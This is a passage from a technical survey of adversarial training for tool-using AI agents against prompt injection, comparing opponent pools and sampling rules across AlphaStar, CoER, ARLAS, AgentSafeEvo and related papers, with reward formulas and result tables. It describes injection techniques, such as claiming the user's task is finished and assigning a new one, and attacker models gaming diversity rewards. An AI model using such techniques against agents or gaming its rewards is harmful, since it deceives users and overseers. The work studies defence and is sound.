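The table below applies three of these rules to an invented pool. A1 is the oldest attacker and A5 the newest. The second column gives each attacker's ASR per attempt against the current defender, and the remaining columns give its probability of selection under each rule.

| Attacker | ASR | Even draw | Newest three | f_hard, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
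| A1 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| A2 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| A3 | 20% | 20% | 33.3% | 10% |
| A4 | 40% | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
| A5 | 80% | 20% | 33.3% | 40% |

In 1,000 practice attempts, the even draw gives the defender 200 against A1, which it always stops. The window leaves out A1, but also A2, an old attacker that succeeds 60% of the time. With f_hard, the defender meets A2 about 300 times and A5 about 400 times. It fails 600 times overall, compared with 400 under the even draw and 467 under the window.

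A defender doesn't always learn more from attacks it fails against more often, so f_var favours attacks with mixed results, as does AdvSim2Real's weighting of old attacks. It would give the five attackers 0%, 30%, 20%, 30% and 20% of the practice, moving some from A5 to A3 and A4. The choice between f_hard and f_var matters less once the defender is strong. If all five ASRs were a fifth as high, f_var would give nearly the same shares as f_hard, because 1 − ASR would be close to 1 for every attacker.

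OpenAI Five's rule gives no fixed shares for this pool, because its scores depend on past games. If the five scores start equal and the ASRs stay fixed, the shares after 1,000 games from the pool are roughly 8%, 26%, 11%, 17% and 38%, which is close to f_hard. After 5,000 games, A5 has about 86% and A2 about 12%. The scores keep moving apart as long as the win rates differ, so the draw narrows even if the opponents don't change. In a real run, the defender would usually get better at stopping A5 and new attackers would join, which would limit the narrowing.

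### How favouring hard opponents can bring forgetting back

Under f_hard, the defender gets no practice against A1 because A1 never succeeds. But the defender may be stopping A1 only because of a skill that later training could erase. An attack's current success rate (ASR) shows whether the defender needs to learn something, but not whether it would keep what it has learned without further practice.

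The three-attack game shows how this can restart a cycle. Suppose the pool holds all three attacks, and they succeed against the current defender, specialist 1, 10%, 90% and 50% of the time. With k = 1, f_hard gives them shares of about 7%, 60% and 33%. That mixture has an ASR of 30% against the generalist and 39% against the best specialist, so the defender moves to the generalist.

With k = 2, the shares are about 1%, 76% and 23%. Specialist 2's ASR against this mixture is 29.1%, just below the generalist's 30%, so the defender picks specialist 2. By the same process, it picks specialist 3 in the next round and specialist 1 after that. The defender keeps cycling through the specialists even though all three attacks are in the pool, because the attack it currently stops makes up only 1% of its training.

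Drawing a small share of opponents evenly from the pool fixes this. If 5% of the draws are made this way and the other 95% follow f_hard with k = 2, specialist 2's ASR rises to 30.1% and the generalist wins again. Recalculating the shares during the round would also help, since attack 3 would gain weight as the defender moved towards specialist 2. Both margins come from invented numbers, so the 5% is an illustration and not a recommended setting.

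A more practical problem is that estimates go out of date. If a developer estimates each ASR only from training games, an attacker with an estimate of 0% is never drawn again, so its estimate never changes. Its true ASR could rise back to 40% without anybody noticing. AlphaStar avoided this by running separate evaluation games throughout training to update its win rates. A developer who copied AlphaStar's formula without the evaluation games would lose much of the protection.

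AlphaStar also set aside games for opponents that had become dangerous again. Its main agents, the ones meant for release, divided their games as follows:

- 35% against current main agents
- 50% against all past players, favouring the hard ones
- 15% against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past "exploiters", which are agents trained to find weaknesses

If there were no such forgotten players or strong exploiters, the last 15% went to the current agents instead.

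### What the AlphaStar comparisons found

Vinyals and colleagues compared several rules for drawing opponents in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one match-up. They measured strength with an Elo rating, which rises with wins against a set of test opponents. They also measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over time.

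| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, even draw | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized draw | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half prioritized draw | 1,540 | 71% |

The first and last rows differ by only 21 points in strength, but by much more in lowest win rate. With no past opponents in training, the agent lost more than half its games to at least one of its own earlier versions. This is the best evidence among these game experiments that a pool prevents forgetting, and that forgetting may not show up in an overall rating.

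The two middle rows are consistent with the card-game result that practising only against the past slows learning. They also suggest that having a pool does more to prevent forgetting than the choice of drawing rule. The prioritized draw scored 130 Elo points higher than the even draw, but its lowest win rate was only one percentage point higher. A developer who mainly wants to stop old attacks from returning could reasonably start with an even draw and a fixed share for the newest attacker.

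In another comparison, Vinyals and colleagues added two kinds of exploiter to the pool. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, a copy of it joined the pool and it restarted from its initial weights to find a new weakness. League exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the pool. They saved a copy under a similar rule, then had a 25% chance of restarting.

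The main agents' Elo was 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 with both main and league exploiters. The total gain of 284 points is much larger than the gain from prioritizing the draw, which suggests that adding new kinds of opponent can help more than choosing better among the old ones. The test was somewhat biased toward this result because its opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run. Part of the gain may also come from the extra computing used to train the exploiters.

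Training main exploiters resembles ordinary red-teaming, where the attacker only looks for weaknesses in the current defender. But main exploiters are also regularly reset to their original weights, which a red-teaming developer might not already do with an attacker. After a reset, an attacker that had narrowed to a few tricks may find different ones, while its saved copy keeps the old tricks in the pool.

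The full AlphaStar run produced almost 900 saved players in 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. Later main agents mostly beat earlier ones, while the exploiters beat one another in cycles, which is encouraging because the main agents are the ones to release. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but the researchers say these matches did not directly test how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

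### Equilibrium weights

The rules that use results so far depend on how opponents do against the current defender. The equilibrium of the restricted game, which policy-space response oracles can use for the draw, takes the other saved defenders into account too. If S(i, d) is the ASR of saved attacker i against saved defender d, the attackers' weights pᵢ are the ones that achieve

max over p, min over d, of the sum over i of pᵢ S(i, d)

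The weights make the mixture of attackers as strong as possible against the saved defender, or mixture of defenders, that resists it best. With a complete cross-play table, a standard optimization program can find these weights quickly.

Suppose the pool holds attacks 1 and 2 and specialists 1 and 2 from the invented game. The equilibrium gives attack 1 two-thirds of the draws and attack 2 one-third. With f_hard and k = 1, attack 1 gets 10% of the draws when specialist 1 is the current defender and 83% when specialist 2 is. The equilibrium weights don't change with the current defender, because they also depend on the defence in the pool that is weak against attack 1, even when the current one resists it.

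The weights found by solving the game don't account for attacks that only a future defence would be weak against. If the pool contains all four attacks and the three specialists, attack 4 gets a weight of zero, because only the generalist is weak against it. Adding the generalist and solving the game again restores attack 4's weight, but only if the developer still has the attack.

The other drawback is the computation needed to keep the cross-play table complete. Small errors in the table can also shift a lot of weight between attackers of similar strength. This is another reason to give each attacker a minimum probability, as Lanctot and colleagues did.

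Equilibrium weights are also useful for choosing what to release and for checking progress. For its first matches against professionals, DeepMind (2019) used an equilibrium mixture of agents from AlphaStar's training. In the later full run, the equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players. Player 40 was in the mixture from day 20 until day 25, when newer agents completely dominated that player. If an old attacker returned to the mixture after a long absence, that would suggest the defender had lost some of its ability to resist that attacker.

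### Which opponents to drop

A developer can drop an opponent by leaving it out of practice or by deleting it, but deletion is rarely necessary because storage is cheap. The usual limit is how many old models can run at once, which is why Zhang and colleagues keep only four past models per role in use in CoER. A developer can rotate which few models are in use and keep the rest in storage.

Near-duplicates should be dropped first because they take up training time without adding anything new. In the five-attacker pool, two extra copies of A5 would raise the share of A5 and its copies from 20% to 43% under an even draw, and from 40% to 67% under f_hard with k = 1. The equilibrium avoids this because copies can split a single weight without changing the mixture's strength.

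To find duplicates, a developer can compare two attackers' rows in the cross-play table. If their attack success rates differ by no more than noise against every saved defender, one of them may be redundant. The developer should still read some of their attacks, because two different tricks can have similar success rates. Saving checkpoints less often, or only after the attacker has clearly changed, avoids many duplicates.

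The next attackers to consider dropping are those that the defender now stops every time, though a limited number of attempts can miss rare successes. An attacker with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a true ASR of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence), which is enough for someone who can try many times.

Even a true ASR of zero holds only for the current defender. Suppose specialist 1 is the defender in the three-attack game and the developer drops attack 1, the weakest attack against it. Against an even mixture of attacks 2 and 3, the ASR is 30% for both specialist 3 and the generalist. If specialist 3 becomes the defender, attack 1 succeeds 90% of the time. Attack 1 looked safest to drop because specialist 1 was good at stopping it, but dropping it removed the reward for continuing to stop it.

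A safer approach is to move beaten attackers to an archive and retest them regularly, as with stored attacks. Ten attempts per attacker are enough for a first check, because an attacker whose ASR has returned to 30% has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If a longer cross-play test confirms that the defender has got worse, the attacker returns to the training pool.

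## A full training run with past opponents, and what the pool added

A pool is only one part of a training run, so it may contribute little to the final defender's strength. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published CoER, a method for agents that use tools. They trained defenders both with and without past opponents, which makes it possible to estimate what the pool added. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 41.3% of test cases against the untrained defender and in 0.2% against the one trained with the full method. Past opponents account for only about 2 percentage points of that drop. Most of the rest came from a final stage in which the defender imitated stronger models.

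### What happens in one episode

The defender receives a task, such as buying a product, and works on it by calling tools. Some tool results contain places where the attacker can insert text. When the defender reaches one, the attacker writes an injection, the software inserts it, and the defender carries on. The attacker can use each place only once, but it sees what the defender has done so far and which of its own attempts have failed, so it can change its approach during the task. The attacker can't see the defender's private reasoning. Both start as copies of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights.

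At the end of the episode, one program checks whether the attack succeeded and another checks whether the defender completed the task. Both programs inspect the recorded tool calls or the final state of the simulated accounts and files, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

Under adaptive attack, the untrained defender completed 61.1% of its tasks but only 39.6% safely. In more than a fifth of cases, it did what both the user and the attacker wanted.

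### Preparing the attacker

The attacker gets feedback on whether it succeeded only at the end of an episode, so it would learn slowly if it started with few approaches. CoER therefore begins with imitation. Two stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attacked the untrained defender, and the checking program kept 3,995 successful conversations. The attacker learned to reproduce all 11,655 attack turns in them, including failed attempts that preceded a success, because these show how to revise an attack.

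Imitation raised the attacker's success rate against the untrained defender from 38.8% to 49.6%, counting only cases in which the defender reached an injection point. The joint training that followed raised it to 65.7%.

### The two reward functions

Joint training uses reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

| Result of the episode | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task completed | 0.05 | 1 |
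| Attack fails, task not completed | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds | 1 | −1 |

The attacker gets the 0.05 only if all its attempts were in the required format. If the attack succeeds, the defender gets −1 whether or not it completed the task, so it can't make up for a leak by finishing the job.

Let s be the safe completion rate and a the attack success rate (ASR) per episode. The attack fails and the task stays unfinished in the remaining 1 − s − a of episodes, so the defender's average reward is

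s − 0.2(1 − s − a) − a = 1.2s − 0.8a − 0.2

A defender that refused every task would always get −0.2. Attempting the tasks is better whenever 1.2s is greater than 0.8a, which means more than two safe completions for every three successful attacks. The untrained defender already met that condition comfortably, so refusing everything would have lowered its reward.

The attacker gets the same reward for a failed attack whether or not the defender finishes its task, so the game isn't zero-sum. The guarantees for fictitious play and double oracle don't apply to it, so the case for CoER's pool depends on experiments.

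### How a checkpoint gets into the pool

CoER saves each model every 10 versions and may change the pool every 20. Zhang and colleagues selected the defender from step 430. This schedule allows for about 43 saved copies by that step, but CoER can use only four past models per role at once.

One of the four slots is for a newcomer on probation. To leave probation, it needs at least 32 scored episodes in each of the seven task domains, or 224 in total. Until it has enough in a domain, it plays in at least three-quarters of that domain's episodes that call for a past model of its role. The newcomer was often the current model until recently, so part of the "historical" practice is against fairly recent opponents.

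After probation, a checkpoint competes for the other slots on fitness, which is its average reward. CoER averages up to 200 recent rewards within each domain, then averages the seven results, so a domain with many episodes doesn't dominate. For attackers, fitness leaves out the formatting bonus and is simply the success rate. The chance of selection is

wᵢ = fitness of i − lowest fitness among the candidates + 0.01

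pᵢ = wᵢ / (the sum of w over all candidates)

Here are the chances for three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Fitness | w | Chance of filling the first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.21 | 64% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 33% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3% |

Candidate C succeeds half as often as A but is only about a twentieth as likely to be selected, because the formula subtracts the lowest score from every score. Scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 would give the same chances.

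These chances determine which checkpoints fill the slots, not which one plays in each episode. CoER draws without replacement, so with three slots free, A, B and C would all be chosen. With two free, C would be chosen about 10% of the time. When there are at least twice as many candidates as slots, CoER discards the worse half before drawing.

Like other rules that favour hard opponents, this one could bring forgetting back, because an attacker that the defender has learned to stop is likely to be dropped from the pool. Zhang and colleagues call the fitness score a heuristic and acknowledge that they haven't fully tested how sensitive the results are to the pool's settings.

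### How much practice uses past opponents

CoER divides the episodes that contain attacks among four pairings:

| Attacker | Defender | Share of attacked episodes | Which model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 40% | Both |
| Past | Current | 25% | Defender |
| Current | Past | 25% | Attacker |
| Fixed template | Current | 10% | Defender |

A fixed template is a ready-made injection that doesn't change during training. The current defender takes part in the first, second and fourth pairings, which make up 75% of attacked episodes. It faces the current attacker in 53% of those episodes, a past attacker in 33% and a template in 13%. A quarter of all training tasks have no attack, so past attackers appear in about 23% of the defender's practice overall.

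The current attacker takes part in 65% of attacked episodes and faces a past defender in 38% of those. It still faces the newest defender in most of its episodes, so it has a strong incentive to look for new weaknesses.

The training logs give some idea of how useful the past models were. In the first third of the run, the newest attacker succeeded less often against the current defender than the past attackers did, by 1.8 percentage points. In the last third, it succeeded more often than they did, by 7.6 points. The newest attacker also succeeded more often against past defenders than against the current one, by 5.5 points in the first third and 4.3 in the last. Both sides therefore seem to have improved on their recent versions, which is some evidence against a large cycle. But the tasks and opponents changed throughout the run, and a pool of four fairly successful models is a narrow sample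 of past opponents.

### Refining the defender with demonstrations

After joint training, CoER runs its saved attackers against two stronger teacher models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers adapt to each teacher's actions as they would to the defender's. CoER keeps runs in which the teacher finished the task and resisted the attack, removes those with problems such as tool errors or too many repeated calls, and selects one run per training task.

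This gave 4,907 demonstrations under attack. Zhang and colleagues added 853 successful runs without an injection, to help preserve the defender's ordinary skills, and trained the defender to imitate all 5,760. Each demonstration provided a complete sequence of safe actions to copy, whereas the feedback in reinforcement learning had only reflected how well each episode ended.

### How much each stage contributed

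Zhang and colleagues tested each defender on 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker whose weights stayed fixed. They repeated the test with three random seeds, and the table shows the averages. ASR is the share of cases in which the attack succeeded in a single episode.

| Defender | ASR | Tasks completed | Safe completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed templates | 31.0% | 63.2% | 46.7% |
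| Trained with a learning attacker, no past opponents | 28.1% | 68.5% | 52.9% |
| Trained with a learning attacker and past opponents | 25.8% | 69.1% | 54.8% |
| The same, then refined with demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.5% | 76.2% |

Replacing fixed templates with a learning attacker raised safe completion by 6.2 percentage points. Adding past opponents raised it by another 1.9 points, and the demonstrations raised it by 21.4 points. When there was no attack, the defender completed 80.5% of ordinary tasks after training with the full method, compared with 77.9% before training.

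The 0.2% depends heavily on the attacker. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks in a test from AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, the ASR per case was 37.4% for the untrained defender, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after refinement. Joint training accounted for nearly all of this reduction. Refinement on the demonstrations lowered the ASR by only 1.7 points, though it raised safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, refinement cut the ASR for a stronger set of fixed injections from 17.4% to 2.0%. The benefit of the demonstrations clearly extends to some other attacks, but the 0.2% is probably specific to attackers like those used to collect them.

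### Past attackers, past defenders or both

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions in which only one side met past opponents. Every version used templates in 10% of attacked episodes. The three versions with history used past opponents in 50%, either all on one side or split equally between the two sides. The version without history used current pairs in the other 90%. This table comes from one evaluation of each defender, before any refinement. The last column is the success rate of each version's attacker against the untrained defender, again counting only cases that reached an injection point.

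| Past opponents in training | ASR | Safe completion rate | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.48% | 51.73% | 57.40% |
| Past attackers only | 27.97% | 52.15% | 58.20% |
| Past defenders only | 27.55% | 52.65% | 63.10% |
| Both | 26.37% | 54.09% | 65.65% |

Adding past attackers, which should protect the defender most directly, raised safe completion by only 0.42 points, or 5 cases out of 1,187. Adding past defenders raised it by 11 cases, and adding both raised it by 28. These results don't support always adding past attackers before past defenders, but the 6-case difference is far too small to support the opposite order either.

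The effect on the attacker looks larger. Practising against past defenders raised its success rate by 5.7 points, while giving the defender past attackers raised it by only 0.8. More varied defenders may have forced the attacker to learn methods that work on more than one model. This matters particularly in CoER because the attackers also test the teachers in the refinement stage.

Most of the pool's benefit to the defender came on long tasks. Attacks succeeded 25 fewer times against the defender trained with both kinds of past opponent than against the one trained without any. Of that difference, 22 came from tasks that took the untrained defender at least eight tool calls when it wasn't under attack. On tasks that took four to seven calls, the number of successful attacks was the same. Longer tasks may give the attacker more chances to revise its approach, so an average over mostly short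 tasks could hide some of a pool's effect.

### Is the pool's effect larger than the noise?

Across the three evaluation seeds, the standard deviation of the safe completion rate was about 1 point for the defender trained without past opponents and 0.8 for the one trained with them. The 1.9-point difference between their averages therefore has a standard error of about 0.8, so chance in the evaluation probably doesn't explain all of it. The 2.4-point difference in ASR is clearer, with a standard error of about 0.6.

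The single-evaluation table is weaker evidence. The defenders faced the same cases, so the gap to expect from chance depends on how often their results differed. If two defenders differed on a fifth of the cases (an invented figure), chance would typically produce a gap of about 15 cases. The gap of 28 between "both" and "none" would then be suggestive, and the gaps of 5 and 11 would mean very little. The defender trained without past opponents scored 51.73% in this evaluation and averaged 52.93% over the three seeds, so repeating the test can change a result by more than either one-sided pool did.

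A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues repeat only the test with different seeds. They compare one training run of each kind, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different results from one run to the next. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a second pair of runs would show a gap of 5 points, no gap or a gap in the other direction.

The choice of test attacker also biases the comparison towards the pool. The attacker came from the run with past opponents, so that run's defender had trained against the same line of attackers and the other defender had not. An attacker from an unrelated run would make a fairer test. Longer training does not obviously explain the pool defender's advantage, since it came from step 430 and the defender without past opponents came from step 550.

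Past opponents probably helped a little. Several complete training runs of each kind, tested against outside attackers, would settle the question much better than more evaluation seeds.

### What the retained attackers added to the demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on the refinement stage. They started with either the untrained defender or the jointly trained one, then trained it on demonstrations that the teachers had produced under either fixed attacks or the retained attackers. They kept the teachers, source tasks, number of demonstrations and number of training updates the same throughout.

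| Starting defender | Attacks on the teachers | ASR | Safe completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed | 15.00% | 58.97% |
| Untrained | Retained attackers | 5.98% | 66.98% |
| Jointly trained | Fixed | 9.01% | 65.04% |
| Jointly trained | Retained attackers | 0.25% | 75.40% |

Using the retained attackers instead of fixed attacks raised safe completion by 8.0 points for the untrained defender and 10.4 for the jointly trained one. Starting from the jointly trained defender instead of the untrained one added 6.1 points with fixed attacks and 8.4 with the retained attackers. These effects are several times larger than the effect of past opponents during joint training, so the attackers seem to have been more useful for collecting demonstrations than as opponents in joint training.

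However, the comparison is between trained and fixed attackers, not between old attackers and the newest one. Using only the final attacker against the same teachers might have given most of the benefit. Testing that would require a third set of demonstrations, collected with the final attacker alone.

The defender in the top row, which had only imitated teachers under fixed attacks and had never trained against an attacker, completed 59.0% of cases safely, compared with 54.8% for the defender trained jointly with the full pool. The quality of the teachers probably explains much of this, because the test attacker succeeded against GLM-5.2 itself in only 0.4% of cases.

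### ARLAS trains against every earlier attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, tested a simpler pool. Their method, ARLAS, keeps every past attacker but no past defenders. The agent works on web tasks in BrowserGym, a set of simulated sites, and holds invented private details such as a password. The attacker tries to make the agent reveal these details.

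Training begins with imitation of 10,000 episodes by larger models, filtered to those in which the attacker or the agent succeeded. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each of the agent's practice episodes, the software picks an attacker at random from all the checkpoints so far, with equal chances.
2. At each step of the task, up to five, that attacker adds an injection to the page and the agent chooses an action.
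3. If private information leaks, the attacker gets 1 and the agent −1. If the agent completes the task, the rewards are reversed. If it does neither, both get −1.
4. The newest attacker practises only against the newest agent, so it gains nothing from tricks that work only on older ones.
5. Both models update, and the new attacker joins the pool.

Wang, Li and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but step 3 breaks that condition when both sides get −1.

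Each iteration uses 128 tasks with 16 episodes per task, for a total of 2,048 episodes. By iteration 15, the last one reported, the agent faces the newest attacker in only one-fifteenth of these, or about 137. CoER, by contrast, uses the newest attacker in more than half of the defender's attacked episodes.

Drawing attackers evenly from the pool can also add noise to ARLAS's training signal. Like *AdvSim2Real*, ARLAS compares each episode's reward with the average for the same task. If a task's 16 episodes use different attackers, an agent can score above average just because it faced a weak one. Using the same attacker for all 16 episodes would avoid this, but the agent would then practice against only one opponent on each task.

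To measure the pool's effect, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a version in which both sides faced only the newest opponent. Starting from Google's Gemma3 12B, the full method produced an agent that was safer than the one from this version against every attacker tested on BrowserGym tasks held out from training. They also tested the agents on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, where ASR is the share of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

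| Agent | ASR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 12B, untrained | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS without the pool | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |

Training with the pool lowered the ASR by about 1 point, while training without it made the agent no safer. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the population of attackers is critical, but SPAG's result in the last row counts against that. SPAG, an earlier self-play method, did as well as ARLAS, and the paper describes such methods as typically pairing only the newest models. A pool may therefore not be the only way to get this small improvement.

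The results for the second model, Qwen3 14B, are less encouraging. The table gives the ASR per episode on BrowserGym for attackers and agents from different points in the run.

| | Untrained agent | Agent, iteration 5 | Agent, iteration 10 | Agent, iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 4% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Attacker, iteration 5 | 7% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Attacker, iteration 10 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
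| Attacker, iteration 15 | 12% | 14% | 10% | 17% |

The attackers improved steadily, as each column shows. The agent hardly improved. Its rates against the first three attackers stayed about the same, so it neither forgot nor learned much. The final agent did worse than the untrained one against the final attacker, though the difference could be partly noise, since the standard errors are 1 to 2 points. The final agent did complete more tasks under that attacker, 38% compared with 30% for the untrained one.

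Wang, Li and colleagues point out that this model was already hard to attack, which left little room for improvement. The small share of practice against the newest attacker may also have limited improvement, because the agent met the most effective attacks least often.

### AgentSafeEvo uses a learning attacker and no history

Continuing to train the attacker may matter more than storing past opponents or attacks. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model against a fixed attacker and against a learning one. In each iteration, the current attacker writes new tasks, the current defender attempts them and both models update. The procedure stores no past opponents or attacks, so this is latest-only training.

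The attacker does more than in CoER or ARLAS. It writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return, and it can hide the attack in any of them. A judge model gives the defender 1 or −1 for safety and 1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward over several attempts.

With that reward, the attacker does best with a task on which the defender fails every time. But the defender learns nothing from identical rewards, so AgentSafeEvo gives more weight to tasks with mixed results. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i, and σ̄ is the average of these over a group of tasks, then

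weight = 1 + λ(σᵢ − σ̄) / (the largest distance of any σ in the group from σ̄)

If λ is 0.5, a value made up for this example, three tasks with standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The attacker's update uses the same weights, which encourages the attacker to write tasks the defender can sometimes handle.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns give the ASR on two safety benchmarks, and the last two give accuracy on benchmarks of ordinary ability.

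| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | MCP Security Bench | ALFWorld | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| Learning attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 40.1% |
| Learning attacker and task weights | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because they differ only in whether the attacker learns. The fixed attacker also wrote new tasks throughout training, so the gains of 8.1 points on the first benchmark and 5.7 on the second came from changing how the attacker wrote tasks. On a third safety benchmark, AgentDojo, even the full method barely improved on the fixed attacker, with an ASR of 6.2% compared to 6.7%.

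Wang, Wen and colleagues also ran a cross-play test on 100 seed tasks held out from training. Each defender resisted every saved attacker better than the defenders before it. Against the final attacker, the ASR fell from 92.6% for the original model to 49.8% for the final defender. So a latest-only run can improve both attacker and defender without visible forgetting, at least between the few stages tested. But the averages cover six types of attack and could hide a loss of resistance to one of them.

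The same order of importance seems to hold in CoER, where the learning attacker raised safe completion about three times as much as the past opponents did. A developer who still trains against a fixed set of attacks should probably switch to a learning attacker before building a pool.

### What it costs to run a pool

CoER's joint training used 56 GPUs, 16 to update the two models and 40 to generate episodes. Of those 40, eight ran past attackers and eight ran past defenders, so the pool took 16 GPUs, or 29% of the total. Storing past models is much less demanding, since 43 copies of the defender take up about 0.8 terabytes.

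The pool also makes the other GPUs less productive, because half of the attacked episodes include a past model and so train only one side. Zhang and colleagues don't report the total compute used for joint training or for the teachers' demonstrations, so nobody can calculate how many GPU hours the extra 1.9 points took. A fair test would give the version without a pool the same number of GPU hours.

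ARLAS avoids some of this overhead by training adapters instead of full models, so all its past attackers can share one copy of the original weights. It still has to run an old attacker at every step of an episode, which isn't necessary with a pool of stored attacks.

Other choices can easily slow training more than the pool does. Zhang and colleagues replaced PPO, CoER's learning method, with GRPO, which ARLAS and AgentSafeEvo use. Each step of training against fixed templates then took seven to eight times as long on the same GPUs. PPO trains a second model to predict the final reward, while GRPO runs each task many times and compares the results.

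For a developer with access to a stronger and safer model, the cheapest first step is probably to collect demonstrations from it under fixed attacks. The next step is to train an attacker to produce harder demonstrations, and the one after that is to add a pool of past models. A developer whose own model is already the strongest available has no stronger model to imitate, so it has to rely more on joint training. In that case, even a small benefit from past opponents may justify using a quarter of the GPUs for them.

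## Keeping the attacks different from one another

Training on a pool protects the defender mainly against the techniques its attacks use, meaning the ways they get a model to depart from its instructions. A pool of thousands of attacks may contain only a few techniques. One common technique in prompt injection is to claim that the user's task is already finished and then give the agent a new one. An attacker can apply that technique to hundreds of tasks in hundreds of wordings, and a defender that trains on all the resulting attacks may learn little about any other technique.

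### Why an attacker repeats itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward an attacker for varying its attacks. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) defines the reward R(y) of an attack y as the average harmfulness of the responses it produces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual objective is to maximise the average R(y). Suppose three techniques succeed 60%, 55% and 50% of the time. An attacker that uses all three equally succeeds 55% of the time, while one that always uses the best technique succeeds 60%, so training favours repetition.

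*Stable-GFlowNet* instead trains the attacker to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward. In the example, the three techniques would get shares of about 36%, 33% and 30%, and the average success rate would be 55.3%. But the rule applies to individual texts, so a technique that works in 90 wordings would get nine times the share of one that works equally well in 10.

Rare techniques also have few chances to be reinforced, because methods such as GRPO reinforce only the attacks that score above their group's average. If the attacker uses a technique 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attacks won't include it. Those groups can't reinforce it, even if it works better than the attacker's usual technique.

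Saving more checkpoints of an attacker may not add much variety. Each checkpoint continues from the one before, and training methods limit how far each update can move the model. An attacker that relies on one technique will probably still rely on it ten updates later, so 20 saved attackers from one run could behave like only two or three different ones. None of the papers discussed here measures how alike successive attackers are, so developers have to work out for themselves how far apart to save checkpoints.

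Many methods try to prevent repetition by rewarding attacks that differ in wording or in their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate these comparisons. Two injections that use the same technique can look very different because one forwards an email and the other transfers money, while two that use different techniques to make the same transfer can look alike. *CoFiBreak* (2026) similarly finds that the distance between embeddings depends partly on the attack's harmful goal.

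An attacker can also exploit a reward for variety. He et al. describe how attackers trained with a method called RL-Hammer earned this reward by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text, while keeping the same technique. PISmith, another training method, rewards unpredictable word choice but reduces that reward once attacks succeed often enough, so the attacker has less incentive to explore just when it has found an attack it can repeat.

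### Does a learning defender keep the attacker varied?

A defender that keeps learning should make repeating a tactic less effective, because it learns to stop whatever the attacker uses most. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing Self-RedTeam's self-play with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into a published list of 35 tactics. A single tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks with the fixed defender, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play.

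The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied when compared by embedding, and harder for the original model to predict. The model's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 24.74 on these attacks and 8.62 on the other attacker's. High perplexity is weak evidence of new techniques, because nonsense also has high perplexity. The tactic counts are more informative, although they exclude any tactic that isn't on a fixed list.

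Self-RedTeam uses self-play and lets each role write private reasoning before it acts. Without that reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of the three methods compared.

A less encouraging result comes from Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, which followed three training runs with separate attacker and defender models. Each run had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava embedded the attacks and calculated

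diversity retention = (average distance between attacks on the same request, after training) / (the same average before training)

A value of 0.75 means the attacks have lost a quarter of their original spread. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt against the original defender rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points, so the attackers became much stronger as their attacks became less varied.

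The attacks took time to become less varied. Diversity retention reached 1.66 after two updates in one run and stayed above 1 for the first eight updates in another. A developer who measured it only early in training would have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

Comparing attacks on the same request avoids the problem *CoFiBreak* describes with harmful goals, but the measure still compares texts rather than techniques. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that all three runs had fallen below 0.75, so the final values may slightly exaggerate the narrowing.

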